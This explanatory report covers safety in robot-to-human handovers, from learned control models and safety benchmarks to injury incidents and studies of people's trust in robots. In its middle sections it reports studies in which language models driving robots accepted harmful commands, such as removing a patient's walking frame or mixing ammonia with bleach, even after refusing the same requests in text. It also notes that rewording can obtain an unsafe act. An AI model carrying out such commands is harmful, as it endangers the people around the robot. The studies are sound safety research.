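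The robot's arms were also compliant, meaning they yielded when the person pulled. To measure what touch and compliance each contributed, the team tested three versions of the robot with ten people. Each person did ten trials with each version, 300 in all. In half of the trials, the robot was supposed to release the box. In the other half, it had to hold on for 30 seconds while the person touched the box, gripped it without pulling, or gave it short tugs.

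| | Touch history and compliance | Compliance only | Touch history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Smoothness (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Without the touch history, the robot responded correctly in only 10% of trials in which someone gripped the box without pulling. Marra and colleagues attribute such errors partly to compliance, because when a hand moves the robot's arms slightly, the model may treat the movement as a sign that the person is taking the box. Without compliance, people sometimes pulled the box away before the robot's hands had opened, and 4% of trials ended in a drop.

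The full system's ratings matched its performance. It was the most reliable version and the fastest, so participants didn't have to choose between speed and reliability. All ten participants rated it the safest, and nine ranked it first. The other ranked compliance without touch first because it felt smoother, despite its 54% success rate.

The full system's median delay of 1.70 seconds was still more than three times as long as an entire exchange between two people. Much of this delay probably comes from the training examples, in which a human operator controlled the robot and waited about a second after the participant announced a pull before releasing the box. The model also plans its movements in batches and carries out 0.8 seconds of them before it processes new readings, which may add to the delay.

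The full system still responded correctly in only 60% of trials with short, sharp pulls. In one of the failures, though, the participant had pulled for about two seconds, which is hard to distinguish from taking the box. The experiment used only a box, so it provides no evidence about mugs or knives.

### Holding without pulling

The success rates of 93% and 97.5% are not comparable because the two teams disagree about when a robot should let go. Marra and colleagues consider it a mistake to release a box that someone is gripping firmly but not pulling, whereas Li, Shao and Hsu designed their robot to release an object in that situation.

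The better rule depends on the person. A patient with weak arms may be able to hold a cup but not pull it away, so a robot that waits for a pull could fail to release it. The newcomers who held on and told the robot to let go would have had the same problem. But someone who steadies a heavy box while deciding where to put it may not be ready for its full weight, and would be safer with a robot that waits for a pull.

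Speech could settle many of these cases. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues recommend that robots take verbal communication into account, and Li, Shao and Hsu suggest adding language to their method. If the person says "I've got it", the robot has a reason to release the cup without waiting for her to pull on it, though it should still check that her grasp is firm.

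## What changes when a learned model decides what the robot does?

A robot that releases a cup when someone says "I've got it" needs software that interprets speech. In many new robots that software is a learned model, which may also choose what to fetch and who receives it.

### Programs, planners and action models

A programmed controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. To hand out screwdrivers, it might move the arm to a tray, close the gripper, carry the tool to a fixed point and open the gripper when a person pulls on the tool with a force of 3 newtons. It does not take requests, so an odd request cannot make it fetch a knife.

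A language-model planner turns a request into steps. If a worker asks for "something to tighten this", the planner might choose the screwdriver, then run one program that grasps it and another that delivers it. Engineers still write those programs, but the model decides which ones to run and on which object.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, such as the one Marra and colleagues trained, goes straight from images and an instruction to motor commands, so nobody writes down the path of the arm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, explains how developers train one. They start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations, many of them from people steering a robot remotely. The fine-tuning uses behaviour cloning, which in its usual form minimises

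−Σ log *π*(*a* | *o*, *l*)

Here *π* is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's action *a*, given the camera image *o* and the instruction *l*. The formula scores only how well the model imitates the demonstrator. If nobody asked a demonstrator to hand scissors to a toddler, the recordings contain no example of refusing to hand them over.

Some robots use both kinds of model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's July 2026 release, in which a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people and plans the task while a VLA moves the body. Developers register the VLA as a tool that the reasoning model can call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). A request for coffee therefore passes through two learned models before the robot moves.

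### Why the old tests cover less

An engineer can test a programmed release by checking that the gripper opens at a pull of 3.1 newtons but not at 2.9. Because the release rule is written in code, the engineer has good reason to expect the same result tomorrow, whatever the receiver is wearing. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no line of code that sets the release force, and its output may depend on anything in the image, including the colour of a sleeve.

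Testing every case is not practical either. Thirty objects, ten kinds of receiver, twenty ways of asking and ten room layouts make 60,000 combinations. At a minute each, trying every combination once would take 1,000 hours, and one success would not show that the next attempt will succeed.

The old tests still apply to the robot's body, because an arm's stopping time and how hard it hits at a given speed don't depend on which software sent the command. But the tests no longer cover the model's choice of object, receiver and movement.

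Developers partly fill this gap by automating the search for failures. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a method in which one model makes ordinary tasks difficult, for example by editing the scene or adding moving obstacles, and another rates how the robot's model responds. This finds more failures than a fixed list of questions would, but it cannot show that none remain, and the rating model can make mistakes.

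### Three ways to get a handover wrong

A learned model can misjudge the situation. For example, a robot might give scissors to a toddler who holds out her hand. Even if the arm moves slowly, offers the handle and waits for a firm grasp, the robot should not have offered her scissors.

It can also execute a sound plan badly. For example, the planner might correctly decide to bring an adult a mug of tea, but the VLA tilts the mug on the way and spills the tea over her wrist.

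A learned model can also follow an instruction it should refuse. For example, a visitor tells a care robot to take a patient's walking frame out of her hands and put it in the corridor. The robot recognises the frame and the patient, and gently takes the frame from her.

The failures need different remedies. More practice at carrying mugs won't teach a robot to keep scissors from children, and training it to refuse cruel requests won't help if it mistakes the scissors for a spoon. Misjudgement and wrongful acceptance often occur together, because a model that misidentifies an object can then classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

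### Can models recognise physical danger?

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term semantic safety for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. Examples include not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and not pointing a knife at a person. Context also matters, since grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.

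The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognize when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The situations were generated from hospital injury reports and from photographs that software had edited to add hazards. The test portion has 2,273 instructions, with 1,140 human labels. The highest agreement with people was 84.3%, achieved by a model given a "constitution", a set of written rules generated from data. Automatically amending another generated constitution to add nuance raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

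An agreement rate of 84.3% means that the model's answers differ from the human labels on about one question in six. The team deliberately wrote many questions near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so this disagreement rate should not be read as an accident rate.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, is harder. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* and report scores for the leading models of September 2025:

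| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury, from four choices | 319 text scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | Same scenarios | 88.7%, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Same scenarios | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | Same scenarios | 66% for the top models |
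| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 s on average |
| Point only to objects that meet the robot's stated limits | 164 generated images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at identifying a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. A robot that hands over objects needs the second skill more, since every handover is an action. A robot in a kitchen also works from video, and accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5 when the scenario came as video instead of text.

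The 0.75-second timing error is large for a handover, because two people exchange an object in about half a second. A model that late could detect the danger after the exchange is over.

These scores may overstate how well the models perform, because Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed. People probably disagree about cases like a seven-year-old asking for scissors, but a robot in a home still has to deal with them. The image test is a weak measure of usefulness, because a model that points to nothing breaks no limits.

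The team fine-tuned a robot reasoning model on 200 extra examples in which it had to list the objects and check each one against the constraint. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model tested, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. A fairly small amount of the right data may therefore reduce violations substantially, at least on questions that resemble the training examples.

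### What the 2026 models add

According to Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also report that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is near and lets the robot resume only when the area is clear. Google DeepMind built the model and ran the comparison, so independent tests would be useful.

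The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how the planner behaves while directing a VLA. Parada writes that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is uncertain. Asking is often the best choice in a handover. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether a cup is hot can ask the person who filled it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests a similar decision, whether to recover from a problem autonomously or let a human take over.

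Timing remains a weakness. On a test of finding the video frame in which an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is too large for timing the release of an object, so the planner should leave that timing to faster software.

Google DeepMind does not present these models as safety equipment. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about its safety framework, the company calls the ability to detect people and stop "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) prohibits use in healthcare and wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which on a strict reading rules out handing a patient a mug of hot coffee.

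### Refusing in text and complying with an arm

Early evidence on how models handle harmful instructions came from text-only tests. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts written for robots and judged a model unsafe if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable. The tasks that models accepted included taking away people's mobility aids. A summary from King's College London, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, reports that every tested model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

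The strict criterion makes sense for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but it doesn't show how often a model fails. Azeem and colleagues also found that models treated people differently according to personal descriptions. When GPT-3.5 predicted how close people would want a robot to be, it chose "far" only for an autistic person. A robot that acted on this prediction would make that person reach further for a cup. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and none of these prompts controlled a robot.

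*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven 2026 models on five instructions in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. Following the others would mean putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water, or mixing ammonia with bleach. The team kept the models and tasks the same and varied how the models could act.

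| What the model does | Setting | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a user's request for instructions | Text | 73% |
| Plans as a robot's controller | Text | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | Simulation | 25% |
| Moves the grippers, using camera images | Simulation | 19% |
| Moves the grippers, with a list naming the objects | Simulation | 18% |
| Moves the joints, using camera images | Simulation | 19% |
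| Moves the grippers (six models, 612 trials) | Real robot | 18% |
| Moves the joints (three models, 252 trials) | Real robot | 41% |

Poor visual recognition cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. The models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples when they planned in text as a robot's controller, but never when they controlled the simulated grippers with the same list of objects.

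The last two rows are hard to compare because they cover different models. The real trials with joint control did not include GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused none of their 201 real trials with gripper control. Without those two models, the refusal rate for gripper control rises from 18% to about 27%, so the choice of models explains a good part of the gap.

The transcripts show models misidentifying objects, and also attempting harmful tasks after identifying the objects correctly. In some trials the Sol models described the doll as a white bag-like object. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of its 22 trials with gripper control, and still tried to mix them in 18 of those 21. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and stabbed it, although it had refused in every text sample.

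Sun and colleagues also found that only 12 of the models' 214 safety refusals on the real robot came in the middle of a task. This is worrying for handovers because the receiver can change after the robot sets off. For example, a robot bringing scissors to an adult may find a toddler reaching for them when it arrives.

Each task in the experiment had a single wording, another language model labelled the simulated trials, and the stabbing task used a doll instead of a person. None of the tasks was a handover. The central result is still convincing because the drop appears for every model and the real robot closely matches the simulation for gripper control, so a good refusal score in text is weak evidence that a robot will refuse.

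*Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a smaller test of six models on four of the same instructions. Four of the models refused to harm the human-shaped object in most trials. Because the test reuses instructions, it is not much of an independent check.

People can also sometimes obtain an unsafe act by rewording an instruction that a model would otherwise refuse.

### Training an action model to be safe

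Refusing is mainly the planner's job. To stop the VLA from spilling tea or hitting an elbow, researchers can train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a score. SafeVLA adds safety constraints to this training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes the usual approach as a penalty on expected cumulative cost, which amounts to maximising

*R* − *λ*(*C* − *b*)

*R* is the expected reward for doing the task, *C* is the expected total safety cost, *b* is the maximum cost allowed, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. During training, *λ* rises while *C* is above *b*.

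A limit on average harm can hide a serious accident. Suppose brushing a hand counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting a face hard counts as 100. A robot that brushes a hand in each of 100 deliveries has the same average as one that makes 99 clean deliveries and hits one face. *VLSA* (2025) also objects that training with such a limit treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. Its method adds a layer of constraints while the robot is running, without retraining the model.

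ShieldVLA keeps the training approach but bases the rewards on an estimated safe operating region, meaning the situations from which the robot can still avoid a violation. A gripper moving towards a hand 5 centimetres away is already outside that region if it needs 7.5 centimetres to brake. Inside the region, training rewards progress on the task, and near the edge it rewards recovery.

Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. However, 43% of the safety cost remains. The safety scores used in training come from a vision-language model's assessment of images, so the action model may learn the vision-language model's mistakes.

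Unlike a chatbot, a robot can physically injure people with its mistakes during training, for example by spilling hot coffee on them. To avoid this, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action and how likely a collision is. However, the robot may learn the wrong behaviour wherever the predicted video differs from reality.

### A conventional controller underneath

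None of this training guarantees safe movement, so a sensible design puts a conventional safety controller between the learned models and the motors. The planner chooses the mug and the VLA generates a movement. The controller then applies fixed limits on speed, force and distance, in some designs through a safety filter. If the VLA outputs a speed of 0.9 m/s near a person's chest and the limit is 0.60 m/s, the arm moves at 0.60 m/s.

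Engineers can test this controller in the old way, since its rules are short and retraining the model does not change them. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a survey of language in robots, concludes that explanations and intermediate plans make a robot easier to inspect but do not guarantee that it avoids collisions. It argues that claims about deployment must still be judged against hardware safeguards.

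The next table shows what such a controller does in five cases.

| What the robot does | What the controller measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swings a mug towards a chest at 0.9 m/s | Speed above the limit | The arm slows down |
| Presses a hand against a table | Force above the limit | The arm stops |
| Hands scissors to a toddler at 0.1 m/s | Low speed and force | The handover goes ahead |
| Serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy | Low speed and force | The handover goes ahead |
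| Takes a patient's walking frame gently | Low speed and force | The handover goes ahead |

Checks on speed, force and distance don't detect what an object is or who is receiving it, so a robot can pass every check while gently handing over the wrong object. The readings are much the same whether an adult or a toddler takes a pair of scissors, and tightening the limits would only make the delivery slower.

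Detecting that a robot has chosen the wrong object requires a check on what its action means. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several such checks. One, Safety Chip, compares each proposed action with written rules, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again. A rule might forbid the robot to pick up scissors while a child is in the room. That rule works only if the robot recognises both the scissors and the child, which requires the same kind of judgement that failed in the tests.

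Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: each slice has holes, but the stack stops most hazards. This works only if the holes are in different places. If two checks each miss one danger in 100, independently of each other, both will miss the same danger one time in 10,000. But if they share a camera and a shelf blocks its view one time in 200, both will fail at least that often, or 50 times as often as if they were independent.

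The layers can also interfere with each other. The VLA that Marra and colleagues trained to hand over a box commits to 0.8 seconds of movement at a time. If a safety controller slowed the arm during that time, the robot could release the box on schedule but before it had reached the person's hands. Developers therefore need to test the model and the controller together as well as separately.

Most studies in Sárosi's review focus on physical safety, the part of safety that a conventional controller handles best. The most dependable safeguard against handing over the wrong object may be to limit what the robot can reach. Azeem and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot show a general model to be safe could instead validate the robot for a particular setting. For example, a café arm that can reach only lidded cups cannot hand anyone a knife, even if its model badly misjudges the request.

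## Who has been hurt, and why?

A café arm that can reach only lidded cups is safe largely because of how people have set it up. Most of the recent injuries that reached the news happened because the setup let people stand within reach of a fast-moving robot. Most of these robots were dancing, kicking or playing chess rather than delivering anything.

The evidence is mostly bystander video and short press reports. A video can show that a robot hit someone, but finding the cause usually requires the robot's logs, which the operator or manufacturer holds.

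### A fall and a bleeding nose

The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. In February 2026, the technology news site Futurism described a video in which a G1 loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be its operator tries to catch it. The robot hits the ground, thrashes its limbs and strikes him in the nose, which bleeds heavily.

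Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed the software that gets the robot back on its feet. He wrote that Unitree had trained it "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

The explanation fits the way engineers train such software, which is usually reinforcement learning in simulation. A simple score for each attempt to get up would be

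*r* = *ah* + *bu* − *ce*

Here *h* is the height of the head, *u* is how upright the torso is, *e* is the effort of the motors, and *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each one counts. Unitree's own formula may differ, but if the simulation contains only a robot and a floor, a leg swing that would have hit someone's face scores the same as one that would have hit nothing. A larger penalty for effort would make the movements gentler, but the robot still wouldn't check for people.

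Chen's account is plausible, and Futurism adds that G1s in other videos often thrash after a fall, though not always. However, Chen says he works for a competitor, and the video fits at least one other explanation. The robot was in the middle of a routine, so its software may have kept playing the routine's movements after it fell. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a similar case at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026. A robot tripped seconds into its performance and then threw kung-fu kicks while nearby performers backed away. If the kicks came from the routine, retraining the recovery software would not help.

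One safeguard would cover both explanations. When the robot detects a fall, it could let its joints go slack and stay down until a person confirms that nobody is within reach. Cutting the motors makes a standing humanoid collapse, but one already on the floor can't fall any further. Operators also need to know not to catch a falling robot. Most people would try, especially with an expensive machine, and that brings their face close to its arms and legs.

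Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has taken a different approach. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that its latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes mechanical sense because it leaves the robot less far to fall. But the robot has to finish kneeling before the person arrives, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers a lot of ground in that time. Standards committees are still drafting rules for robots that have to balance.

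### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a show at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, north-west China. According to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, the robot was performing martial arts near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. According to the entry, the robot was probably a G1, and nobody has established the exact cause of the kick.

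Reports disagree about who or what controlled the robot. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, gives the side of the boy's parents, who said that staff were operating it. In the South Korean *Asia Business Daily*, Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) says that performing robots like this one follow programmed moves, and that the boy leaned in during a spinning kick.

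Both accounts could be true. An operator may press a button that starts a stored kick, and the robot then completes the kick regardless of what is in front of it. In that case the operator was the only safeguard, and he either did not see the boy or could not stop the kick in time.

Stopping a robot's kick is harder than stopping an arm on a bench, because the robot is balancing on one foot and may topple if it freezes. The space around it therefore has to be clear before the kick begins. If the kick lasts one second and the leg reaches 0.7 metres, a child running at 1.6 metres per second could start 2.3 metres away and still be hit. Without a barrier, an operator would have to check that whole area before every kick. A solid barrier just beyond the robot's reach would keep people out of reach without anyone watching.

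Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. That comparison is of little use because 100 N is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest, and the force of an impact also depends on speed. ISO/TS 15066 would permit a blow of 280 N to an adult's chest. Either the published figure is too low for a spinning kick, or a limit for adult workers is a poor guide to what hurts a small child, or both.

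### Copying a kick, and a fright without contact

In December 2025, a G1 robot kicked a man whose movements it was copying. *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a machine-written summary from the OECD's incident monitor, presents the case as an example of the risk that robots malfunction. But Futurism, describing what is probably the same video, says the man was performing martial-arts moves in front of a robot that imitated them. If the robot kicked because the man did, the copying worked, but the setup lacked either a separate check on whether anyone stood where the foot would land or enough distance between them.

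Other reports give too little detail to establish a cause. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), also machine-written, says that a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, but it doesn't explain how the robot malfunctioned or how bad the injury was. Lim mentions a G1 that hurt a child in Shanxi Province in March when it swung an arm during a dance.

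A robot can also send someone to hospital without touching them. In March 2026, a woman in Macau was looking at her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Police said that the robot had not touched her and that she was not injured, but that she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. The robot's operator, a man in his fifties, told police he was conducting a test. The evidence is better than in most of the other cases because it includes a police statement. A limit on the robot's force would not have helped her, but it might have helped if the robot had approached from the front or made a sound before it came close.

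### The chess robot in Moscow

The best-known hand injury happened at the Moscow Open chess tournament in July 2022, where a robot arm was playing a seven-year-old boy. The arm removed one of his pieces, and when he quickly reached to make his move, it came down and trapped his finger against the board. Adults took several seconds to free him. His finger was broken, and he finished the tournament in a cast.

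Video shows the accident, and two chess officials described it to Russian media. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to answer. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules. The officials' account of the sequence of events matches the video, but their view of who was at fault deserves less weight because Lazarev's federation had rented the robot.

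The boy seems to have reached in before the robot had finished its turn. When a robot captures a piece, it first takes the captured piece off the board and then puts its own piece on the empty square. The boy may have thought the move was over after the first step. The same mistake against another child would lead to bumped hands, but this robot could not reliably detect a hand that arrived early.

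A camera or a light beam across the board could have kept the arm away until the hand was gone. Limiting the gripper's force would have been even simpler. A 50-gram chess piece weighs about 0.5 N, so with a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each fingertip has to squeeze with only 0.5 N to hold it. A gripper limited to ten times that force could hold any piece on the board and would be very unlikely to break a finger. The arm would need its own limit, because it could still break a finger by pressing it against a table, however weak the gripper is.

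### The allegations against Figure AI

Figure AI is a Californian company that builds general-purpose humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint's allegations at length.

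Gruendel says that when he joined, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the risks of its robots. In July 2025 he ran impact tests on a robot. According to the complaint, it moved at superhuman speed and produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain. He calculated that those forces were more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

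The force needed to reach twenty times the pain threshold depends on the part of the body. If the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are a rough stand-in for the threshold, that force would be 1,300 N for the face and 5,600 N for a blow to the chest. A test of how hard a robot can hit also does not show how it moves in ordinary use, and many machines that people work beside could kill them at full power.

The refrigerator incident is therefore the more important allegation. Gruendel says that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to the robot and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. If that happened, the robot could strike a dangerous blow that nobody intended while a person was within reach.

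The complaint also says that Figure first cooperated with Gruendel's effort to add an emergency stop and then more or less abandoned it, and that someone had a safety feature removed because they disliked how it looked. An emergency stop would have been useful, but nobody could have pressed it in time to prevent the first punch, because a fist moving at 5 metres per second crosses half a metre in a tenth of a second. Keeping staff away from the robot, which Gruendel says he urged, would have protected them better.

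Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The status of the case is unclear, and no ruling, settlement or trial date had surfaced by early October 2026.

The complaint gives one side's version, from someone with money at stake, but its claims are easy to check because they refer to test data, Slack messages and a dented door. DDG, a law firm that summarised the complaint, argues that a company whose product depends on close physical contact with people has greater safety obligations. That seems right however the court rules on the dismissal.

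### What factory records show

Industrial robots have a much longer record, and official data cover it better. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries. About four fifths involved stationary robots, and in a similar share a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of these workers were maintaining a robot at the time.

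In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in reports of severe injuries made to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, resulting in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, resulting in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

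Neither count can be turned into a risk per hour, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near the robots. But the pattern is useful. A fence protects workers during normal production, but not when they open the gate to clear a jam or replace a part. Cutting the power and locking it off before anyone goes in keeps the robot from restarting.

The audience in Xinjiang, like a mechanic inside a fence, was within reach of a machine that would carry out its next movement whether or not anyone was there. Keeping people and robots apart would have prevented both kinds of accident. A handover requires the person to be within reach, so the robot has to either detect the hand and respond to it or be too weak to injure it.

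The finger amputations are the injuries in the record most relevant to handovers, because a receiver puts their fingers near the gripper. But factory machines can be far stronger than a cobot, so the figures are a better guide to which body part is exposed than to how badly a cobot would hurt it.

### Has anyone been hurt in a handover?

None of the injuries described here happened during a handover. The chess accident comes closest, because a person and a robot were taking turns moving small objects in a shared space, and the robot closed in on the person's hand when it should have waited.

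We can't conclude that handovers are safe, partly because official records would miss most of the injuries a handover is likely to cause. US employers covered by federal OSHA have to report a non-fatal injury to the agency only if an employee loses an eye, has an amputation or is admitted to hospital as an in-patient. The table applies that rule to some real and imagined cases as if they had happened at an American workplace.

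| Injury | Would the employer have to report it to OSHA? |
|---|---|
| A robot's operator gets a bloody nose | Only if the hospital admits him |
| A robot kicks a child in the audience | No, because the child is not an employee |
| A café robot drops coffee on a customer | No, for the same reason |
| A worker takes a knife from a robot, needs stitches and goes home | No |
| A gripper cuts off a worker's fingertip | Yes |

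Incident databases rely instead on the press, which favors dramatic events. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016, but only two about a robot that smashed a glass booth at a Chinese trade fair that year and injured a visitor. Such databases are more likely to include a humanoid in a clown wig kicking a child, which makes a popular video, than a patient scalding her wrist on a cup from an assistive arm, which she would probably report to a nurse.

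Robots have also made too few handovers outside laboratories for rare injuries to show up, and underreporting makes such injuries much harder to detect. If the public hears about only one injury in 100, a million handovers with no reported injury could still include about 300 injuries.

By recording near misses, operators can find hazards before anyone is injured. A robot with a force sensor in its wrist already measures every hard tug, and a camera can record each dropped cup and each hand that comes too close to the gripper. A company that kept these records could discover within weeks that its rule for when the robot lets go is a bad one. Gruendel's complaint alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses.

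## Do people trust robots more than they should?

A person who has seen a robot's near misses can stand further back, watch it more closely or stop using it. Several experiments have tested whether people become more careful in this way. Most used robots that give directions or make requests, so they are only indirect evidence about handovers.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a mock fire after watching it fail. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and it did this badly for half of them. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes one such failure. The robot, steered by a hidden researcher, entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

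The participants, mostly college students, did not know what the experiment was about. While they sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers used artificial smoke to fill the hallway the participants had come through, and the smoke set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit. It was pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had entered through.

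All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. This surprised the researchers. According to the technology blog Ubergizmo (2016), the test began with 30 people, but the researchers dropped two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room. If the two who stayed are counted, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot.

The team also tried more blatant failures on smaller groups. For some participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the larger test followed it, compared with 11 of the 16 in the smaller tests. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap,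 so the blatant failures probably did put some people off.

### Was it a mistake to follow?

Participants clearly relied on the robot, but it is less clear that they overtrusted it. The way they had come in was full of smoke, so taking the other exit the robot pointed to was sensible whatever they thought of the robot. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because it had no visible exit, but at most 16 people faced it.

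One failure may also be too little evidence to justify ignoring a robot. Suppose a visitor trusts a building's official guide robot as much as if she had watched it get nine out of ten trips right. One failure lowers her estimate of its reliability to nine in eleven, or 82%, which may still be better than guessing in an unfamiliar building.

The experiment can't show whether the earlier failure reduced trust a little, because everyone in both halves followed the robot. It also doesn't show that everyone would always follow. Only 13 people saw the failure, so the true share of people who would follow the robot after seeing it fail could be as low as 79%, at 95% confidence.

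Participants may also have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm, in which case following the robot would have seemed safe. The smoke and alarm made the danger more convincing but don't rule this out. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will show how people behave in a real emergency. His view carries some weight because he was on the 2016 team. He also describes another team's simulated evacuation, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

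The presence of other people may explain part of that difference. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar, 2020) suggests that evacuees may follow one another instead of the robot. The 2016 participants met the robot one at a time, so they had no crowd to follow.

The robot's label may have mattered too. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and several participants said the lit-up sign was one reason they followed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the team's worry that people believed in the robot's "stated purpose" even after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. People might likewise trust a café robot labelled "Safe Handover Assistant" even after seeing it drop cups repeatedly.

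### Orange juice in a flower pot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, gave participants more time to decide than people had in the smoke experiment. Participants met a home companion robot that worked either correctly or faultily, and it then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this did not seem to make much difference to whether they did as it asked. What the robot asked for had a significant effect, particularly whether the results could be undone.

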